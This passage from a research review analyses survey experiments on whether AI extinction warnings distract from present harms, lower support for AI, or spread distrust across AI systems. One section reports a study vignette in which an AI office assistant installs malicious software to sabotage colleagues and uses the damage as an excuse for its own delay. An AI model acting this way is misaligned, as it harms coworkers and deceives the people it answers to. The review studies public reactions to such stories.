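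| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
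| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. The adjusted p-value is higher because it accounts for how many tests Hoes and Gilardi ran.

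The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a step on the five-point scale. They also made it seem more capable of causing present harms, by roughly half to two-thirds as much. The headlines therefore added to concern about present harms rather than drawing it away, although after adjustment for multiple tests this increase is clear only in Study 1. Ratings of how likely present harms are also rose, but after the same adjustment chance could explain the increases.

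Only one result suggests that warnings draw concern away from present harms. In Study 2, ratings of how significant the impact of present harms would be fell by 0.42, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. In the same study, ratings of how likely those harms were rose. If both results are real, readers came to see present harms as more probable but less important, as one would expect if they were comparing them with extinction. Study 3 used the same question about impact and found a small rise instead.

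### How large a fall Study 3 rules out

The main article gives no confidence interval for Study 3's result on impact, but readers can estimate one from the coefficient (+0.11) and the p-value (0.45).

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance. In a large sample, a p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero. So:

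standard error ≈ 0.11 ÷ 0.755 ≈ 0.146

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate:

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

Study 3 is therefore hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.18 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or 2% of the scale's range. The same calculation gives an interval of about −0.18 to +0.32 for likelihood and about −0.11 to +0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale. If seeing extinction headlines once lowers concern about present harms on any of these measures, the drop is probably very small.

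This is not enough to dismiss Study 2 entirely. Its result of −0.42 lies well outside Study 3's interval, and chance alone would rarely produce two results so far apart. Nationality might explain the difference, since half of Study 2's participants were British and all of Study 3's were American. But if the Americans in Study 2 didn't change their views at all, the British average must have fallen by about 0.84 points, which is a large effect for reading five headlines.

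Another possible explanation is that Study 3 used a longer questionnaire. Participants in Study 2 rated one statement each about existential risks, present harms and benefits, while those in Study 3 rated all of the statements in each category. The control group in Study 3 therefore had more opportunity to compare present harms with extinction, even without reading any headlines. If that comparison makes present harms seem less important, the questionnaire could have hidden some of the headlines' effect.

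A cautious reader could weight both studies equally, which gives an average fall of about 0.16 points, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.05. The interval includes zero, and even the largest fall in it is only 4% of the scale. So there is good evidence that warnings don't draw a lot of concern away from present harms, but the evidence that they don't draw away a little depends on trusting Study 3 over Study 2.

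The finite pool of worry theory may predict only a small fall in concern about present harms. In Study 3, the extinction headlines raised the rating for existential risks by only 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. If that extra concern came equally from three other worries, each would fall by about 0.1 points, too little for this experiment to detect. The falls would be smaller still if some of it came from worries unrelated to AI, such as crime or the cost of living. Hoes and Gilardi's results are therefore better evidence against the claim that warnings make people stop caring about present harms than against the theory itself.

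### How far the result can be trusted

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If none of them were true, about three or four would still pass the usual significance threshold by chance. But they registered the distraction hypothesis before each study, so they didn't find it by searching through the results. Adjusting for multiple tests makes it harder for any effect to count as real, which is a sensible precaution when researchers claim to have found one. Here they conclude that there is no consistent displacement, and the adjustment helps that conclusion by making the estimate of −0.42 narrowly miss the threshold. A better reason to doubt the effect is that they did not find it again in Study 3.

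The headlines are a more serious limitation. Participants read five short texts once and answered questions immediately afterwards, and repeated warnings might have larger effects of either kind. ChatGPT rewrote the texts in a constant style, so no participant read a warning as its author wrote it. Real warnings sometimes compare extinction with present harms or call those harms a distraction. Such warnings may be more likely to draw concern away from present harms than warnings that deal only with extinction.

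The control group is also the wrong comparison for some versions of the distraction claim. Its members read nothing, so the experiment shows the effect of adding extinction headlines to what people already know. Critics often mean that a newspaper runs a story about extinction in place of one about biased policing software. Testing that would require comparing people who read extinction headlines with people who read about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but the coefficients in the article compare extinction readers only with the control group. Even if extinction coverage leaves concern about bias unchanged, it could replace a story that would have raised that concern.

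Asking people to rate each harm separately is the right way to find out whether they stop caring about present harms, but politicians and campaigners have to set priorities. Trippenbach and colleagues note that most people want strong regulation of AI but rank the issue low against other public concerns.

Experts' answers also depend on the format. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, covered 24 risks and found that overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came 20th by severity. But it came 8th when the experts each picked the three risks that most concerned them. (The experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, while everyone chose from the full list, so the format may not account for the whole difference.)

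In their first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank outcomes, by impact in Study 1 and by both impact and likelihood in Study 2. They give no figures for these rankings, but they write that bias, misinformation and job losses remained people's top priorities after they had read about existential threats. Extinction evidently didn't overtake those harms, but it could have moved up the list past one or two others.

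The ratings also don't measure worry directly. Participants judged what AI can do, what will probably happen and how much it would matter. The finite pool of worry hypothesis is about emotion, and someone can still believe that AI systems are biased while worrying about it less. Evensen and colleagues' pandemic survey has the same weakness, and they recommend that future studies include more measures of emotion.

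Nobody appears to have repeated Hoes and Gilardi's experiments in 2025 or 2026. In their Harvard study, Kestin and Soares asked about the risk of extinction and how high a priority it should be, but not about present harms, so the study can't show whether one worry replaced another. All three of Hoes and Gilardi's samples date from the first half of 2024, when fewer people had heard warnings of extinction. People who have already heard the argument may react less to hearing it again, but they may also have had time to change their priorities in ways that a few minutes of reading wouldn't.

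### Attention, money and lawmakers' time

Hoes stated the conclusion more carefully than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Her wording allows that warnings could still draw concern away from present harms in places where a survey of the public wouldn't detect it.

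In the pandemic research, British people considered climate change about as serious as before, yet the share of tweets that mentioned it fell by more than half. If extinction warnings had the same effect on the discussion of AI, people would still tell a pollster that biased algorithms worry them, but newspapers would cover bias less and officials would feel less pressure to act on it. A survey respondent can rate both risks as serious, but newspaper space, research grants and legislative time are limited, so giving more to one risk can leave less for the other.

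People's willingness to act may be limited too. Weber describes a "single action bias", in which people who take one step against a danger tend not to take a second, perhaps because the first step relieves the worry. She found that in the early 1990s, farmers who were concerned about global warming typically made one change, such as irrigating their land or insuring themselves against price falls, and hardly ever made several. Similarly, a person who signs a petition against superintelligence might feel that they have done their part on AI and ignore the next petition, about facial recognition, even though they are no less concerned about that issue. This is only an analogy, and farmers protecting a harvest are in a very different position from voters.

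*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, makes a similar distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against the idea that warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether they divert institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulation. In support of the distraction concern, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

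The limited evidence on institutions mostly counts against the idea that warnings draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that current harms were still getting attention in policy and public debate even as existential risk received more. They add that interest in immediate concerns had in some cases grown too. But interest in AI generally grew after ChatGPT appeared, so coverage of present harms could have increased and still been lower than it would have been without the warnings. Researchers can't rule this out because they have no control group for newspapers or parliaments, as they would in a survey experiment.

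## Do warnings lower opinion of AI's benefits and of AI in general?

Psychologists have found that people's judgements of risk and benefit are linked. Even before any test on AI, this makes it plausible that extinction warnings lower people's opinion of AI as a whole, although someone could believe such a warning without thinking worse of AI in general.

### The affect heuristic

In surveys, people tend to rate riskier technologies as less beneficial, even though dangerous technologies that stay in use are often very useful, because people have little reason to put up with a danger that brings them nothing. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) attributes the survey pattern to an "affect heuristic", in which people base both judgements on a general good or bad feeling about the technology.

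In one of their experiments, students rated the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies, and some had to answer quickly. The link between high risk ratings and low benefit ratings was stronger among the hurried students, who probably relied more on feeling. In another, students read about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text covered either risks or benefits. Students who learned that a technology was riskier often lowered their estimate of its benefits, although they had learned nothing new about those.

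If people judge AI the same way, an extinction warning should make them feel worse about AI, and that feeling should lower their opinion of its benefits in medicine or at work, even if the warning never mentions either. But this depends on the bad feeling attaching to AI in general. Someone who thinks of superintelligence and medical software as separate things could feel worse only about superintelligence.

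Warnings could also raise people's opinion of AI's benefits, because they suggest that AI will become extraordinarily capable. A machine that could outwit all of humanity might also be able to cure diseases. News of a reactor accident is different, since it doesn't suggest that nuclear power produces more electricity than people thought. Critics who call extinction talk hype assume something similar about warnings. A warning could therefore make AI seem both more frightening and more useful, and the two effects could cancel out.

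### One sentence about the end of humanity

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested very short messages on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults. The survey ran from 17 to 27 March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

Everyone read a definition of AI. One group also read that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group instead read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and the control group read neither. People then gave their views on developing AI, public funding for AI research and banning AI altogether. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

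| Sentence | People | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 2.50 |
| Hopeful | 504 | 2.59 |
| Alarming | 490 | 2.41 |
| Both | 473 | 2.55 |

Support was 0.09 lower after the alarming sentence than after no sentence, a difference that chance could explain. The only clear difference was between people who read the hopeful sentence and people who read the alarming one. Even those who read only the alarming sentence were slightly favourable to AI on average, scoring just above the scale's midpoint of 2.

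The paper doesn't give a confidence interval for the drop of 0.09, but readers can work one out from the group sizes and the standard deviation, which was 0.93 in both groups:

standard error ≈ 0.93 × √(1/490 + 1/469) ≈ 0.060

−0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.060 ≈ −0.21 to +0.03

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the sentence didn't lower support by more than about a fifth of a point, but much weaker evidence against smaller drops. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.09, researchers would need about 1,700 people in each group, more than three times as many as Bingaman and colleagues had.

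The sentence also mentions "many dangers" and disrupted lives, so any small drop in support may have come from those parts rather than from the mention of extinction. Everyone, including the control group, also read a definition that described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves". Anyone who finds that idea sinister was already uneasy before reading the alarming sentence.

The researchers also varied the pictures people saw. Each person saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, friendly robots, murderous AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no picture. The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they changed the effect of the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful sentence, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the alarming one.

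This suggests that the villains account for most of the small drop. If the pictures were spread evenly across the groups, people who read the alarming sentence without seeing the villains averaged about 2.48, almost the same as the control group. The comparison is rough, because some of the control group saw the villains too. It also depends on picking out the lowest of 16 combinations, each seen by only about 100 to 140 people, and the lowest of many small groups is usually low partly by chance. Still, news stories about AI often use such images, so some of the effect that people attribute to extinction warnings may come from the illustrations.

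An earlier master's thesis by Obozintsev used full articles instead of single sentences. Students read about AI as a source of progress, as a danger that could run out of control, or as both. Those who read the article with both themes felt more positive, but neither theme had any other discernible effect on their emotions. This fits poorly with the affect heuristic, which requires a warning to change people's feelings before it changes their opinion of AI's benefits. However, the sample was narrow, since all the students attended the same American university.

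Outside experiments, people usually hear both praise of AI and warnings about it. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found that 55% of the news coverage they examined from March to October 2020 presented AI as progress, while 33% presented it as a danger out of control. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention each of these ideas when describing AI in their own words. In the 2021 experiment, people who read both the sentence praising AI and the one warning about it supported AI about as much as people who read neither, so a warning may do little to lower people's opinion of AI when praise comes with it.

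How people described AI in the 2022 study also predicted how much they supported it. That doesn't show that alarming coverage lowered support, because people who already dislike AI may be quicker to think of the *Terminator*.

### Longer articles

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found much larger effects in an experiment from May 2024. A 405-word negative article about AI lowered readers' ratings of AI's impact by 0.80 on a seven-point scale and their support for developing AI by 0.67. It also raised support for regulation. Trust in science fell too, perhaps because readers blamed scientists for creating the problem or because a bad mood affected all their answers.

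Palm and colleagues removed people who read too fast from the groups given an article, but not from the control group. This partly undoes the random assignment, because the groups are no longer alike in patience. If patient people are more critical of AI to begin with, the article will seem to have lowered support more than it did, and if they are less critical, its effect will seem too small.

This problem probably can't explain the whole result. Suppose the researchers removed a fifth of the article's readers and the article had no effect at all. For the remaining readers to score 0.67 below the control group, patient people would have to differ from impatient people by:

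0.67 ÷ 0.20 = 3.35 points

That is more than half the distance between the ends of a seven-point scale, which is hard to believe. A smaller difference between patient and impatient people could still have inflated the effect somewhat. For example, a half-point difference would produce a bias of 0.10.

The paper's text also gives identical coefficients for two different outcomes. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

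A greater problem for the backlash claim is that a 405-word article can make many points against AI. The experiment measures their combined effect, so a critic of extinction warnings can't attribute all of it to a single point. The same is true of Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet, which also mixed catastrophe with other concerns.

### Feelings, benefits and policy in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

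Hoes and Gilardi come closer to isolating the effect of extinction warnings, because one of their groups read only headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. All three of their studies asked people to rate AI's benefits. The first also asked about a petition for responsible AI development, and the second added questions about how powerful AI is, how people feel about it and whether they support policies to govern it.

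However, their article reports the effects of the extinction headlines only on existential risks and present harms. It gives no estimates for benefits, feelings or policy support. It does report how people rated the benefits overall. In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of producing benefits than existential catastrophe, and that the benefits were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi take this as a sign that people have a balanced view of AI, but the ratings don't show whether the headlines changed that view.

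Hoes and Gilardi have put their data in a public archive, so other researchers could calculate the missing effects. If people's ratings of benefits vary about as much as their ratings of present harms, Study 3 was large enough to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

If extinction headlines work through the affect heuristic, people should feel worse about AI and rate its benefits lower. If the headlines mainly make AI seem powerful, people should rate its power higher and might rate its benefits higher too. Participants in Study 2 answered questions about all three, so their answers could show which explanation fits better.

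People can want rules for a technology they value, as most frequent flyers do for aeroplanes, so the greater support for an AI regulator among Roniger's readers is not evidence of a backlash.

### Warnings about electricity

If messages that never mention extinction lower opinion of AI as much as extinction warnings do, any bad news about AI might have the same effect.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans in 2025. Some participants read that using AI for every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses, and that AI as a whole might one day need as much as the Netherlands or Sweden. Others read that AI could greatly reduce energy use and carbon emissions in buildings. The control group read nothing. All participants then answered on scales from −100 to +100.

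| Outcome | Negative text | Positive text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| AI's effect on humanity | −10.5 | +1.8* |
| AI's effect on own life | −5.7 | +3.3* |
| AI's effect on own work | −5.7 | −2.3* |
| Intended use of AI chatbots | −9.3 | −0.6* |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 | −4.2* |

Each figure is the difference from the control group, and an asterisk marks a difference that chance could explain.

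Besides changing people's opinion of AI's environmental effects, the negative text made them expect AI to be worse for humanity and plan to use chatbots less. They also rated AI's effects on their own lives and work lower, but these drops are less certain because they are not statistically significant without control variables such as age and previous AI use. These two ratings are the best test of the affect heuristic, since a text about power stations contains no information about whether AI will help someone at work.

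The other results have a more direct explanation than a general dislike of AI. Someone who has just learned that AI may worsen climate change has a good reason to expect AI to be worse for humanity, and might use chatbots less to save electricity.

The negative text also made no clear difference to whether people preferred AI-enabled or traditional thermostats, fridges, security cameras or washing machines, although a household appliance is a more concrete thing to reject than "AI". It didn't clearly reduce people's interest in paying for a chatbot either.

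In one respect, the positive text had a wider effect than the negative one. It was about heating and energy use in buildings, yet it raised readers' interest in a paid chatbot subscription by 8.0 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers may treat different kinds of AI as one category. If so, an extinction warning could affect opinion of ordinary software in the same way. But readers of the negative text, which named ChatGPT, did not become less willing to buy an AI fridge, so consumers must distinguish between kinds of AI to some extent.

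Whether the texts cited a scientist or a news article made little difference. People who read any of the texts also felt less informed about AI and the environment than people who read nothing, perhaps because they realised how little they had known. Opinions formed on the spot like this may change easily, and may change back just as easily. Brodeur and colleagues measured only immediate reactions and recommend that future studies test how long the effects last.

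### Warnings about bias

Critics who say extinction warnings obscure AI's present harms most often cite bias, so it would be useful to know whether warnings about bias make people think worse of AI in general. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a large set of experiments with messages about bias. The institute is a think tank that advises campaigners on communication, and it wanted to help them win support for AI that serves the public interest.

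The FrameWorks Institute published its report in 2026 but ran the three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, with 7,867 American adults in total. Most of the messages explained that AI systems learn from biased data and can therefore harm Black, Hispanic and low-income communities. The control group answered the questions without seeing a message.

The messages did change what people believed about bias. One that compared AI to an echo repeating the interests of powerful people raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% relative to the control group. A version that mentioned bias but not power raised agreement by only 1.75%, which chance could explain. Several other messages also made people less likely to think AI is unbiased.

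None of this shows whether people's general opinion of AI fell. The questionnaires covered bias, policies to control AI, confidence that society can reduce bias, and misconceptions such as the idea that AI can feel emotions. They had no questions about whether AI does more good than harm or whether people want more of it. Many of the messages also ended with a call for AI that benefits everyone, which could reduce any dislike the rest of the message caused.

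Other work by the FrameWorks Institute is more relevant to extinction, because the researchers tried to reduce people's fear. They tested short definitions of AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. Some definitions added that AI isn't conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, the researchers saw people who had argued that AI might take over human society become calmer after reading that it isn't conscious. These people then talked more about how humans could control AI.

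The focus groups had only 36 participants, who could influence one another, and the researchers had no comparison group that discussed AI without the definition. The reassurance also addresses only some extinction warnings, because a system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. Many people who warn of extinction don't think consciousness matters to the danger. The definition may calm people who fear robots like those in films but do little for people who fear a system its makers can't control.

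In a pilot survey of 250 people, those who read a simple definition of AI became less likely to believe that it can develop a consciousness, and also less likely to believe that its results are always accurate. If the affect heuristic were the full explanation, people who became less afraid of AI should also have come to see it as more useful and reliable. The institute has a similar worry, that people who hear that AI isn't conscious might conclude that it is objective and free of errors. Instead, the readers seem to have come away with a more modest idea of what AI can do, both good and bad. This fits the possibility that fear of AI and faith in its benefits are linked because both depend on how powerful people think it is, although accuracy is only one kind of benefit and the pilot had no comparison group that read nothing.

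### Which messages lower support for AI

The experiments used different scales, but dividing each change by the full range of its scale allows a rough comparison.

| Experiment | Message | Outcome | Change as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | One sentence, including "the end of humanity" | Support for AI | −2% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Paragraph on electricity use | AI's effect on humanity | −5% |
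| Brodeur and colleagues | Paragraph on electricity use | Intended use of chatbots | −5% |
| Palm and colleagues | 405-word negative article | Support for developing AI | −11% |
| Palm and colleagues | 405-word negative article | Beliefs about AI's impact | −13% |

Longer messages had larger effects, but length may not be the reason. The experiments also differed in content, questions and date, and AI was much more familiar in 2025 than in March 2020. The table doesn't show that people react more strongly to electricity use than to extinction, because the true effects could be the same. The confidence interval for the single sentence runs from a drop of about 5% to a rise of about 1%, and the interval for the electricity text's effect on expectations for humanity runs from a drop of about 8% to a drop of about 2%.

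A general attack on AI has lowered support for developing it, and a warning about electricity has lowered people's expectations of AI and their plans to use it. Nobody has shown that an extinction warning alone lowers general support. If a single sentence could produce an effect as large as the one Palm and colleagues found, it should have been obvious in the 2020 experiment. Its absence there is some evidence against the strongest versions of the backlash claim, though a small effect is still quite possible.

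Brodeur and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how small the effect on opinion of AI in general might be. Their negative text was about AI's effect on the environment. It lowered opinion of that effect by 29.4 points, and opinion of AI's effect on humanity by about a third as much. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 6% or 7% of the scale. If a third of that carried over to opinion of AI in general, the drop would be a little over 2% of the scale, which is close to the drop that Bingaman and colleagues measured. This is only a guess at the size of the effect researchers should be looking for, because warnings about extinction may not carry over to general opinion in the same proportion as warnings about electricity use.

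No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a message about extinction alone against a control group and then asked about AI's benefits. Such an experiment would need about 1,700 people in each group to detect an effect this small. It should also include a group that reads an equally long and gloomy text about a present harm, such as job loss. Without that group, researchers could not tell whether the mention of extinction caused any drop in support for AI.

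## Does distrust of one AI system spread to others?

An extinction warning can make people distrust translation software only if they treat AI as one thing, so that bad news about one system lowers their trust in the rest. Experiments suggest that people do this with existing AI systems. In polls, however, the public welcomes AI for some jobs and rejects it for others.

### When an algorithm makes a mistake

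*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people, all run before ChatGPT appeared. In the first, 205 Americans read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded care dropped from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. An algorithm had made the decision in half the copies, and a person had in the rest. Readers then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

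The average was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference, meaning that people generalize from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm more readily than from one person's failure to another person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample of 300 people and among 202 people with a background in technology. Across the article's experiments, the gap ranged from 0.46 to 1.00 points.

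Their explanation is that people think algorithms are much alike. In an experiment with 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms that do this kind of work at 5.60 out of 7, and that of people who do it at 4.46. The gap did not vary with scores on a 16-question quiz about AI, so ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to cause it.

An experiment with 403 people provides the best evidence that distrust spreads because people assume algorithms are alike. Some participants also read that different states hire different contractors, so the algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the failure rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer clearly different from the rating for a second person (4.45).

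That result matters because the experiments have no group that read about no failure. People who already thought algorithms were worse than civil servants at this work would have produced the same gap without transferring distrust from one algorithm to another. But they would have had little reason to change their answer on learning that the algorithms came from different contractors. The result isn't conclusive, since participants also read in the note that it would be hard to put these algorithms in one group, which comes close to giving away the expected answer.

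The missing comparison also makes it harder to tell whether the failures changed what people would do. In three experiments, people said they would be less likely to apply for a benefit or a consumer protection service after reading about an algorithm's failure than after reading about a person's. The difference was 0.52 to 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. Longoni and colleagues attributed only 24% to 30% of it to people expecting the second algorithm to fail too. The rest may reflect a preference for having a person handle their claim, whatever they have read.

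In an experiment with 304 people, transference disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. In another experiment, with 400 people, it was stronger among those who felt uncomfortable with new technology. A scandal may therefore reinforce distrust among people who are already wary more than it creates distrust in everyone else.

The main limitation of this evidence for the backlash claim is that the second algorithm always did the same job as the first, or a very similar one. It is fairly reasonable to expect Kentucky's benefits algorithm to fail because Arkansas's did, but much less reasonable to distrust a weather forecast for the same reason.

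### When an AI does wrong on purpose

In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis tested a wider kind of spillover and included a group that read about no wrongdoing. Participants read about an assistant, either an AI or a human, in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant disrupted its colleagues' work by installing malicious software so that it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software by the standard procedure.

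Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do immoral things, such as breaking the law against the orders of someone in authority. In Study 1, 720 Americans rated either chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group. In Study 2, 684 Americans rated AIs and humans in general, and the assistant was named Ezal.

| Group | Study | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Difference |
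|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 1 | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 1 | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2 | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 2 | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10* |

The asterisk marks a difference that chance could explain. (Chance could also explain why the rise in Study 1 was larger for chatbots than for human assistants.)

In Study 2, reading about one AI's sabotage lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, while reading about one human's sabotage hardly changed their opinion of humanity. The double standard in the paper's title refers to this difference in how much opinions changed. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, people thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

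Sabotage raised the rating of the AI called Ezal by 2.79 and the rating of AIs in general by 1.10, so the effect on AIs in general was about 40% as large. In Study 1, the effect on chatbot assistants as a group was about 63% as large as the effect on the one chatbot. This difference fits the idea that blame spreads more easily between similar systems, although the two studies differed in other ways.

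Like Longoni and colleagues, Manoli and colleagues suspect that people see AIs as a uniform group, but they didn't test this. They also suggest that people may have too little experience of AI to hold settled opinions about it. Someone with little experience of AI could react far more strongly to a bad AI than to a bad person, even while judging both groups by the same standard. Suppose they judge a group by the share of its known members who have behaved badly. If they know of 10 AI systems and one is bad, hearing of another bad one raises the share from 10% to 18%. If they know of 1,000 people and 100 are bad, hearing of another bad person leaves the share at about 10%.

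If inexperience is the reason, spillover should shrink as people get used to AI. *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), a survey of Americans by the polling firm Public First, offers a little support for this. The firm compared areas that already had self-driving cars with areas that didn't, and concluded that familiarity seems to reduce worries about the cars. But companies may have launched them in places where people were less worried to begin with.

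Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgements rather than trust. Someone could think AIs are more likely to break the law and still rely on a route planner. Asking about "AIs, in general" also encourages people to lump systems together, because they can't say that a chatbot differs from a program that reads scans.

### Acceptance depends on the job

People distinguish between uses of AI when pollsters ask about particular tasks. A Pew Research Center survey (2025) found Americans more open to AI for analysing large amounts of data than for personal matters such as religion and matchmaking. In the survey, reported by Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 74% of Americans thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, 70% in searching for financial crimes, 70% in finding fraud in benefit claims and 66% in developing new medicines. But 66% said AI should not judge whether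 two people could fall in love, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025).

In one of the news stories that Longoni and colleagues used, a Michigan system for finding benefit fraud wrongly accused many people. Either most Americans hadn't heard of such failures, or they had and still saw a role for AI in this work.

People's views of AI in medicine and law enforcement depend on the task. Most accept it for detecting financial crime. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), based on a survey of 2,500 Americans from 16 to 19 March 2026, reports that most are uncomfortable with AI making diagnoses. In a British survey by King's College London, 78% said they would trust a doctor more than AI to provide psychological therapy, and 5% said they would trust AI more.

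People seem most reluctant to let AI make decisions about individuals. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that between 45% and 54% of Americans want no AI in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let it make these decisions without human supervision.

Supervision makes AI more acceptable in polls, just as it stopped transference in Longoni and colleagues' experiment. Public First found that Americans support AI in various roles as long as humans oversee it. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), a statement from the technology think tank ITIF, reports much the same from Public First's 2024 survey of more than 2,000 British adults.

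Views of AI companions are harder to judge. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 4% of adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support, compared with 42% for finding information. But many people who don't want an AI companion may not object to others having one.

These distinctions don't rule out spillover. People could rate AI weather forecasts far above AI matchmaking both before and after an extinction warning, even if the warning lowered both ratings. CBS News found some evidence of a shared attitude behind the separate answers. People who wouldn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to say the military shouldn't use it to analyse intelligence. The polls therefore show that people's opinions of AI vary by use, but not that these opinions are independent of each other.

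In June 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, according to SSRS (2026), a survey company. Many of them may still be happy for AI to forecast the weather.

### Opinions of AI that doesn't exist yet

People also seem to judge hypothetical AI more harshly than AI as a whole. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which uses nationally representative samples of Americans. Between April and July 2023, the survey covered 1,169 people and then another 1,099 with different questions. Of those asked, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences.

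Answers about AI as a whole are milder. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 Americans conducted for the University of Wisconsin in October 2025. The survey's definition of AI gave mostly everyday examples, such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend films. Of those surveyed, 61.2% at least somewhat supported research involving AI. Asked whether creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, 26.5% agreed and 49.5% disagreed.

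The comparison with AIMS is rough because the samples and questions differ, and because people can want to ban something without thinking it immoral. The gap in time probably doesn't explain the milder answers, though, since American opinion of AI became more negative between 2023 and 2025.

Eom and colleagues also asked about generative AI, which produces text and images. In their tables, 48.6% rated AI's effect on society "mostly risky" or "very risky", the top two options, while 40.3% chose the top two options for generative AI, which were "very risky" and "extremely risky". The stronger wording could explain the lower figure for generative AI by itself, but people may also see the AI they know best as less dangerous than AI as a whole.

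People can want to ban a kind of AI without disliking it. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported banning it. These add up to more than 100%, so some people must have supported both. They may have thought that sentient AI would deserve protection, but that it is better not to create it.

### How the experiments and polls could both be right

People may treat a failure by a familiar system as information about all algorithms but see superintelligence as separate. When a benefits algorithm or an office chatbot does harm, people who know little else about AI learn something about how today's systems behave. A warning about superintelligence is about a machine nobody has built, so it may not change what people think of a route planner. Neither the experiments nor the polls test this hypothesis directly.

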